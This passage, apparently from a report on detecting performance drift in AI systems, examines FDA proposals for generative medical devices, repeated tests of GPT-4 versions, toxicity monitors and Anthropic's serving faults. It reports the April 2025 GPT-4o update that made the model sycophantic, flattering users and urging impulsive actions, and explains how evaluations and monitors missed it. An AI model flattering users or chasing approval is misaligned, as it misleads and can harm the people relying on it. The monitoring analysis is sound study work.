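Without the radiologist, the tolerance is ten times tighter, and the hospital needs a hundred times as much data to enforce it. Increasing monitoring only in proportion to risk would therefore fall well short for the most autonomous devices. The table also makes monitoring look easier than it is for both versions, because it assumes that the hospital eventually learns of every omission. A radiologist's corrections reveal many omissions within hours, but a tool that works alone produces no such record.

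But the radiologist's performance can drift too. At the start, the tool omits 100 findings a year and the radiologist misses ten of them. If radiologists come to trust the tool and catch only 80%, they will miss 20. That increase of ten is twice what the hospital agreed to accept, although the tool has not changed. If the hospital measures the tool's errors by counting corrections, the tool will appear to improve, because corrections will fall from 90 to 80. The hospital could avoid this mistake by having a second radiologist read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the draft.

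Another way to reduce the risk is to limit what the language model decides. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device in which a language model handles the conversation on top of a fixed protocol. A change in the model could still garble what a patient tells the device, but it could not rewrite the protocol. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, though UpDoc may be the only exception so far.

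### Monitoring in exchange for evidence before sale

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three kinds of monitoring that the paper considers:

- *Repeated benchmarking* tests the device again against thresholds fixed in advance. This can detect a change in the device, but, like a library of old mammograms, it cannot detect a change in the patients.
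- *Clinician review* has doctors read a sample of real inputs and outputs. It covers current patients but is slow for rare errors. If 1% of conversations contain a dangerous error, reviewers need to read about 780 to detect a doubling with 80% probability, or eight months' work at 100 a month.
- *Degradation monitoring* looks for changes in patients, data or parts of the model. It can give an early warning, but a change in the data may do no harm.

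The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA acknowledges these supervisors would also need evaluation. If a supplier updates the supervising model, the measured error rate can change even if the device has not.

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to companies that make such devices, so it has an interest in cheaper authorisation. Its argument is still reasonable for a device whose errors are frequent, quickly visible and mild. It is much weaker for a device that acts alone and whose errors have severe consequences, because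 monitoring may take decades to detect an unacceptable change, as the X-ray example shows, and patients are harmed in the meantime.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will do this. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data for that purpose.

The FDA's discussion paper apparently sets no numerical limit on drift, since Crowell & Moring, Hall Render and Innolitics all describe its monitoring proposals and none reports one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper does not specify how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring. Manufacturers are supposed to derive their acceptance criteria from a device's design requirements, but Lenz finds no discussion of how to write such requirements for a device whose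 outputs vary. In her view, the FDA should arguably have settled this before it discussed risk and testing.

### When a supplier changes the model

Many manufacturers build their devices on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update without notice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering controls for changes to generative devices, from internal records to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect. The agency also asks how manufacturers, who remain responsible for the finished device, should detect and evaluate a supplier's changes.

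A PCCP fits these updates poorly because the manufacturer cannot describe a change that another company has not yet planned. The manufacturer could still specify the test in advance, using the original assessment as the reference profile and repeating it after each update. However, a supplier may have trained its new model on the test questions. Innolitics notes that the FDA lists such contamination among the problems with public benchmarks. A contaminated model could score higher without being safer, so the manufacturer would need to keep some test cases private.

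Repeating the test only after announced updates would miss unannounced ones. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether running a performance test every night would be enough to catch them. Nightly tests would detect changes sooner, but with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, they would also produce about 18 false alarms a year. A contract that forbids changes without notice would be more reliable, if the supplier agrees to one.

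The FDA also suggests suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications, but the file would not authorise the model for medical use. Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### Objections to the grid

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It worries that small differences in classification could bring large differences in regulation, leading manufacturers to design devices that fall just inside a less regulated category. A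 harm-based tolerance would avoid this problem because it tightens gradually as the expected harm per error rises.

The FDA is considering treating every device for patients as riskier than one for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber also opposes this, and would instead judge risk by what happens between the output and the treatment. That is sensible for a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment, since a doctor will be involved. But the FDA's caution seems justified when a patient at home changes a dose on a tool's advice, because there may be nobody to catch an error.

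In its comments on the 2025 request, the American Hospital Association also suggested that detailed monitoring plans could help streamline authorisation while maintaining safety, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

### The UK group's four factors

The FDA's grid rates a device before problems occur. The UK expert group's framework, which Rotalinti and colleagues published in April 2026, rates drift by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact.

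Velocity adds the most to a single limit on size. Suppose the tolerance is a 2-point loss of sensitivity, and two diagnostic systems have each lost 1 point, one over five years and the other in a week. A limit based only on size does not distinguish them, but if both continue at the same pace, the first will reach the tolerance in five years and the second in a week. The group counts direction as part of velocity, and wants staff to investigate unexpected improvements as well as declines. But measuring speed takes even more data than measuring size. A service that sees ten women with cancer a month could not detect a 1-point fall in a week, so velocity is useful mainly for measures with plentiful data, such as recall rates.

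The remedy for drift depends on its cause. A new cut-off may be enough after a scanner upgrade, while a revised definition of a disease may require retraining. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels or diagnostic criteria have. They acknowledge that when several causes coincide, there is no reliable way to tell how much each contributed to the decline.

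Impact includes more than clinical harm. Drift that poses little danger overall could still disadvantage a group that the UK's Equality Act protects, or make the use of patients' data unfair under data protection law. A limit on average accuracy would not reveal either problem.

The framework gives no formula for combining the four factors, so two hospitals could reach different decisions about the same drift. It is more useful for deciding what to do after an alert than for choosing the limit that triggers one.

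### European requirements

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, in proportion to the risk. The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which Rotalinti and colleagues expect to include most AI medical devices. Under Article 72, providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

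An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Neither the Regulation nor the Act sets a numerical limit on drift.

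## GPT-4 and GPT-4o updates: what repeated tests showed and what they left out

Unannounced updates affect anyone who uses a language model through an API, the interface through which software sends it requests, as well as device manufacturers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, to measure how much their behavior could change within three months. Both models are long obsolete, but the dispute over the results still helps anyone who has to interpret an alarm.

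### Eight tasks, two versions

| Task | What the researchers counted | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, an arithmetic puzzle | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | up 2 points |
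| Writing code | Programs that ran and passed tests unedited | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia pages | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | up 2 points | up 2 points |

Some of the changes were improvements and others were declines, and the two models often moved in opposite directions. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

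A small change in a score can also hide a larger change in the answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8% of the questions therefore went from a right answer to a wrong one, and up to 4% went from wrong to right. A hospital with a 5-point tolerance for accuracy would have accepted the new version.

Comparing a model's scores on two dates cannot show when between them a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly that year and found that its scores moved in steps. On a reading-comprehension test, ChatGPT's score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. The paper also reports little change between April and May and another notable change between June and July, which suggests updates rather than steady decay.

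### How much of the change was noise

Chen and colleagues estimated the noise floor for one task, the opinion survey, by running each version of GPT-3.5 on it twice. The March version gave a different answer to 2.8% of the questions the second time, and the June version to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the model's opinions changed. Chance alone would have produced about 5% disagreement if both versions had favoured the same answers, so most of the change was real. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the two repeat-run figures the closest published counterpart to his method of comparing a model with itself.

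The noise floor more than doubled between the two versions. A company that set its alarm limit at a multiple of the March noise would have had more false alarms from June, so it would need to remeasure the noise after each update.

Kaplan also points out that neither Chen and colleagues nor the researchers who ran similar studies state how small a change they could detect. The usual sample-size formula puts the minimum detectable drift at roughly 28 points for the 50 problems in the coding test, and roughly 9 points for 100 sensitive questions with an answer rate near 5%. GPT-4's 42-point fall in usable code is therefore convincing, but GPT-3.5's 6-point rise in direct answers to sensitive questions, from 2% to 8%, is weak evidence. Asking the same questions both times probably made somewhat smaller changes detectable.

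The noise floor is much higher for a monitor that compares wording instead of answers. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent the same prompts to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at temperature zero. The number of distinct texts averaged 24% of the number of runs, or about seven in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a different text. These figures are a rough guide, because the paper describes its models inconsistently.

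### A changed habit that looked like a lost ability

In the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, every number in the prime test was prime, so "yes" was always correct. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers instead. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On their reading, GPT-4 had never been able to do the task and had only changed its guess.

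They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it gains during long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust by fine-tuning. An update can easily change the behaviour while the capabilities stay much the same.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and their revised results support the objection for the June version. It called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on which numbers are in the test:

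| Numbers in the test | Accuracy of GPT-4 in June |
|---|---|
| Only primes | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 51.1% |
| Only composites | 99.8% |

The March version's revised accuracy of 84% may not reflect real skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that recognised these from the last digit and called every other number prime would also score about 84%.

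This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers, judged the reasoning mostly sound, and found the right conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. GPT-4 certainly stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

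The coding result is also misleading. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March, so the code itself had, if anything, improved. Formatting may also explain part of GPT-4's large gain on the Wikipedia questions. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer, but the software rejected it because of its format.

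An alarm would have been correct in all these cases because the measurements had moved, but its significance depended on how the model was used. A company that ran GPT-4's code automatically had a broken product in June, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, while a programmer who copied the code by hand might have been better off. Staff need to read some of the answers and try other prompts before deciding what to do about an alarm.

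### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a newer ChatGPT model. The update passed the company's tests but did harm that those tests did not measure. It made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them regardless of merit. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

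OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test such things as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive evaluations and A/B test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

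None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of its launch process. It had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm people who use it in good faith.

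OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

### Why tighter limits would have missed it

A deviation statistic detects a change in behaviour only if the change affects something in the reference profile. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent measures and blocks an update if any of them falls by more than three standard deviations. It will block about 3% of harmless updates, or 37% if it tightens the limit to two standard deviations. With the tighter limit, an update that increases sycophancy but leaves all 20 measures unchanged will also be blocked 37% of the time, by chance, and the staff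 who investigate will look for the wrong problem.

The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test. Lowering the tolerance for a *fall* in approval would not have helped, because users liked the new version.

A limit on unexpected rises might have worked better. The UK expert group wants hospitals to investigate improvements as well as declines, and a sudden jump in approval could have led someone at OpenAI to read the conversations. OpenAI's accounts include no figures from the A/B test, so it is unclear whether approval jumped. Such a limit would also trigger alerts often, since most updates are meant to please users.

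Unlike both kinds of test, the expert testers could notice a problem that nobody had listed. But OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give their opinions. After the rollback, it promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. These commitments are sensible, but OpenAI gave no number for how much sycophancy it would tolerate.

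### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which reports on the model's safety tests, includes two measures of sycophancy. The first uses fixed messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The second measures sycophancy in live conversations during early A/B tests, where it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The live measure is particularly valuable because it can reveal sycophancy in situations the fixed messages don't cover.

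OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October 2025 meant to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI created new test sets for it, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the new version with the one from 15 August. In May 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) listed mental health tests with simulated users. By then OpenAI's reference profile covered much more than it had in April 2025, but OpenAI had added the sycophancy tests only after the failure they were meant to prevent.

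New tests also make it harder to compare versions over time. A 2026 OpenAI system card lists separate scores for the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant. In it, OpenAI warns that readers generally should not compare these scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. To keep a usable baseline, a company has to run the old model through the new test.

A lower score still needs interpretation. OpenAI investigated a score of 0.868 for hateful content in its tests of GPT-5.5 and traced it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

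### Two tests of ChatGPT-5, two months apart

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's internal measurements, but they can repeat their own tests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial ideas. They had a second language model play a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders marked good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and bad ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

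The researchers compared their API tests from early October 2025 with mid-August results for the same 14 openings from the benchmark they had adapted. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The results for ChatGPT-4o barely changed, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

The size of the reversal is less certain. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, and Kirgis and colleagues did not repeat a test on the same day to measure the noise. Human graders scored only the October conversations, and their scores for good behaviour were 2.6 times those for bad behaviour, far less than tenfold. The graders also often disagreed. The correlation between two graders' scores was 0.68 for suggesting help but only 0.21 for sycophancy, which suggests that a precise limit on sycophancy is hard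 to set.

The most likely explanation for the reversal is an ordinary update. The researchers used an API name that OpenAI points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI deployed its update for people in distress on 3 October, so the October tests may have measured the new version. If so, a safety improvement would have triggered a drift alarm.

Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" if the model can change the next day. Developers who use the API can often choose a dated version that stays fixed, though Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept these for only a few months. People who use the ChatGPT app have less control, and API tests may not reflect what they see. ChatGPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the app, even though OpenAI describes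 the API version as the one used in ChatGPT.

### Detecting a changed model from its prose

Long conversations are expensive to run and grade. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper check that needs no judge. A developer repeatedly asks the model for short texts, such as fictional restaurant reviews, and records simple features of each, such as word count and how positive the language is. Later, the developer collects a new batch and compares each feature's distribution in the two batches with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level.

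The test easily distinguished five older OpenAI models from one another, but they ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a far bigger difference than most updates make. In a harder experiment, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from one model with texts from its successor, as might happen if the model were updated while a developer was collecting a batch. The table shows how often word count alone was enough to detect that two batches contained different shares of the newer model's texts.

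| Difference in the newer model's share | 11,000 texts per batch | 22,000 texts per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 100% | 100% |
| 3 points | 97% | 100% |
| 2 points | 0% | 84% |
| 1 point | 0% | 0% |

The detection rate's sudden drop from 97% at a 3-point difference to zero at 1 point is suspicious. About 100 pairs differed by 1 point, so chance alone should have produced about five alarms if the batches were independent. The likely reason there were none is that the two batches in each pair shared most of their texts, which cancels much of the noise. A real monitor would collect fresh texts each time, so it would probably detect a 3-point difference less than 97% of the time.

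The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Dima and colleagues compared each of the five OpenAI models with itself, using a measure of how predictable the texts were, and got no false alarms. But even if the true rate were 5%, all five checks would pass 77% of the time. When they test many features at once, they split the 5% false-alarm allowance among the tests.

The method can also detect a changed system prompt. Dima and colleagues told Meta's Llama 3 to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. Across 3,000 book reviews, its average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. With "brightest and happiest" instead, it fell to 0.48. The test flagged both changes, but the lower sentiment didn't show which instruction the model had received.

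A developer could run this check often and repeat a full assessment whenever it raised an alarm. The choice of prompts would still matter, because a request for a fictional restaurant review contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The model could therefore become much more sycophantic without changing the reviews it writes.

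## Content moderation and Anthropic's serving faults: damage hidden by averages

A model can get much worse for a small share of its users while its average score barely moves. If a share f of requests gets worse by d points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by

f × d

Suppose an assistant handles 80% of requests well, and a fault lowers that rate to 30% for some requests. The last column shows how many requests staff would have to grade before and after the fault to have an 80% chance of noticing the fault in the average.

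| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Requests to grade in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.4 points | about 158,000 |
| 16% | 8 points | about 450 |

If the staff knew which requests to look at, about 15 would be enough, and a random sample of 1,900 contains that many even when the fault affects only 0.8% of requests. When the affected share halves, a monitor that tracks the average needs four times as much data, while one that tracks the affected group separately needs only twice as much.

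### A toxicity monitor with several limits

Websites use classifiers to find toxic comments. A new form of abuse may target one religion or ethnic group, so it can do serious harm while changing little of the text on the site. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that tracks such changes separately from the text as a whole.

Their global measure counts short sequences of characters in a reference batch and a new batch, then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, P and Q. The calculation starts with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2, and measures how far each is from it:

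JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the population stability index. But the result stays finite when a category is empty in one batch, because M includes every category that occurs in either batch. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no categories in common.

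The global limit is 0.30. If the new batch matched the reference except for sequences that had never occurred before, those sequences would have to make up about 17% of the text to reach the limit (about 24% with natural logarithms, which some software uses). A new slur in one comment in a thousand would have almost no effect.

The monitor raises an alarm if any measure exceeds its limit. Xin and colleagues tested it in two settings. In the first, they trained a small classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset, and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. In the second, they trained the classifier on comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and applied it to 3,000 examples from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

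| Measure | Limit | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text distance | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Rate of identity attacks | 0.005 | +0.0325 (alarm) | no data |
| Average identity-attack score | 0.01 | +0.0313 (alarm) | no data |
| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.0065 | +0.2188 (alarm) |
| Average predicted probability of toxicity | 0.03 | −0.0007 | +0.1409 (alarm) |
| Share of comments classified as toxic | not given | −0.0011 | +0.1653 (alarm) |
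| Missed toxic comments as a share of all comments | 0.005 | +0.0123 (alarm) | +0.1311 (alarm) |

The global measure raised no alarm in either test. A limit of 0.25 would have caught the change to DynaHate, but catching the change in Civil Comments would have required a limit below 0.08.

All three alarms on Civil Comments relied on human labels, while the measures a website could calculate without labels stayed within their limits. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live service could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they did not test either.

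### What the classifier missed

Toxic comments that the classifier missed caused the last alarm. They made up 7.7% of the 2017 batch, compared with about 6.5% of the reference batch. The classifier caught 84.5% of the toxic comments from 2017, so half of that batch must have been toxic. If half of the reference batch was toxic too, the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught fell from 87.0% to 84.5%.

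Few websites have that much abuse. If 5% of a site's comments were toxic, the same 2.5-point fall would increase missed toxic comments by only 0.125% of all comments, a quarter of the limit. Assuming that only toxic comments contain identity attacks, the rise in the identity-attack rate would shrink from 0.0325 to about 0.003, also below its limit. So a monitor that raised three alarms in the experiment could well raise none on a real site. Dividing missed toxic comments by the number of toxic comments would avoid this dilution.

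Xin and colleagues describe their limits as settings for risk tolerance, and as operating points for the experiment rather than universal constants. They do not derive the limits from harm or report false-alarm rates. In the Jigsaw reference batch, missed toxic comments made up about 2.8% of all comments. Even if nothing had changed, two batches of 3,000 comments from that source would differ by enough to exceed the 0.005 limit in about 12% of checks.

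After an alarm, the method retrains a small part of the classifier on 800 recent comments, most of which the classifier is likely to get wrong, including toxic comments that look harmless and harmless ones that look toxic. On Civil Comments, this raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 85.0% after retraining on 800 random comments, half of them toxic. On DynaHate, the share rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, compared with 81.7% for random comments.

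Despite the improvement on DynaHate, overall accuracy there rose only from 55.7% to 60.1%, which implies that the classifier now wrongly flagged about 71% of harmless comments, up from 63%. The comparison with random retraining is doubtful. On Civil Comments, random retraining reportedly missed fewer toxic comments (5.0% of all comments, compared with 6.1%) but caught a smaller share of the toxic comments. These results cannot both be true of the same set of comments, so the two methods' figures may come from different sets.

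### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, faults in the systems that run Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, made some of its answers worse, although the models had not changed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the faults.

| Fault | Start | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
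| Wrong characters appeared in answers, such as Thai in an English reply | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next token (a word or part of a word) | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers accidentally sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic does not report how much worse the answers were, so the 50-point fall in the earlier example is only an illustration. A fall of that size would have lowered the average by 0.4 points in early August, far too little for an ordinary test to detect.

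The harm was also uneven because routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too. Consider users who each send 100 requests in five conversations of 20. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, 55% of these users would have at least one misrouted request, and usually only one. If 0.8% of whole conversations were misrouted instead, only about 4% of users would be affected, but they would typically have 20 misrouted requests in a row. The average is the same in both cases. In practice, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

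Sticky routing also makes testing harder. Twenty requests from one conversation provide little more evidence about routing than one request, so a monitor has to sample many conversations.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to a small group of users first. These tests did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A coding test that scores only the finished program gives full marks even if the model makes an error and then corrects it.

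Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it began to investigate only late in the month. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The compiler bug was especially confusing because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

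Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how to reduce the noise. They ran a Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions, then repeated the test with changes that should have had no effect, such as different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores changed anyway, because small rounding errors can alter an answer.

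The test runs both versions on the same questions and counts only those whose scores differ. If the change is harmless, each of these questions is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If many more went from right to wrong, the model has probably got worse. With 2.8% of scores changing, this method could detect a 0.4-point fall with about 14,000 questions. Comparing two separate samples would take 158,000 questions in each.

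Even this test would have missed the routing fault if Anthropic had sent the questions directly to a correctly configured server. Anthropic therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and better tools for investigating users' complaints. It added a check for unexpected characters, which can detect the second fault without measuring average quality.

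### The same problem in 2026

Users again noticed problems before Anthropic's tests did the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
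- On 16 April, it told Claude to write shorter messages, which made its code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The affected share, f, can be zero in a test and substantial in real use. For example, a benchmark that runs each task from start to finish never leaves a session idle for an hour, so adding more tasks would not reveal the idle-session bug. A test that sent prompts through the API would also have missed all three changes, because they affected only products built on the API.

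The shorter-messages instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

Companies can also change a small share of answers deliberately. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly restricted some queries about language-model research in June 2026, to stop people from using Claude to develop competing models. The company withdrew the restrictions after two days and admitted that it should have told users. A customer who monitored average quality on other tasks would have seen no change.

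Outsiders have less data than the company. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker, built in response to the 2025 faults, that repeatedly gives Claude Code programming tasks. A change must be about 14 points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, or about 2.3 points with 1,400 tasks. The tracker can detect a general decline, but a 0.4-point fall in the average would be far too small for it to detect.

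### Separate limits for each group

The obvious remedy is to give each group of users or requests its own limit, but a single group's score varies more from week to week than the overall average does. Suppose a company grades 20,000 requests a week, 400 from each of 50 groups, and its assistant normally handles 80% of them well. The weekly average for all requests has a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Each group's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, about seven times as much.

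Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If each of the 50 groups has a 5% false-alarm rate, the company should expect 2.5 false alarms a week. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 50 tests, so each group's rate becomes 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5%, but it raises the measured fall needed to trigger an alarm for each group from 3.3 points to 6.2.

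The table shows the smallest fall that each monitor would detect 80% of the time, if the company knows the normal rates exactly.

| Monitor | Fall in one group only | Equal fall in every group | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 35 points | 0.7 points | about 3 |
| Separate limits, uncorrected | 5.0 points | not useful, because most weeks have a false alarm | about 130 |
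| Separate limits, corrected | 7.9 points | 2.5 points | about 3 |

Separate limits are worth having because, even with the correction, they can detect a fall in one group less than a quarter of the size needed to show up in the overall average. The correction raises the minimum detectable drift in one group from 5.0 to 7.9 points, and the company would have to grade 2.5 times as many requests to get back to 5.0. The overall average is still better for finding a small decline that affects everyone, so the company should keep both and divide the permitted false-alarm rate between them.

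Kübler and colleagues combine the two approaches for benchmarks. Their pooled test treats all questions as one set, while their "max drop" test uses the task with the strongest evidence of a decline. To allow for the number of tasks, they simulate how large the biggest decline would be by chance. One compressed version of the Llama model lost only 0.11 points on average, and the max-drop test flagged it (p = 0.014) but the pooled test did not (p = 0.21). This may have been a false alarm, since ten harmless versions would produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time. For another compressed version, whose losses were spread over several tasks, the pooled test gave much stronger evidence of a decline than the max-drop test.

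They also use a third test, which combines the evidence from each task, and flag a model if any of the three gives a p-value below 5%. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 15% by the Bonferroni argument, though it was usually lower in their simulations.

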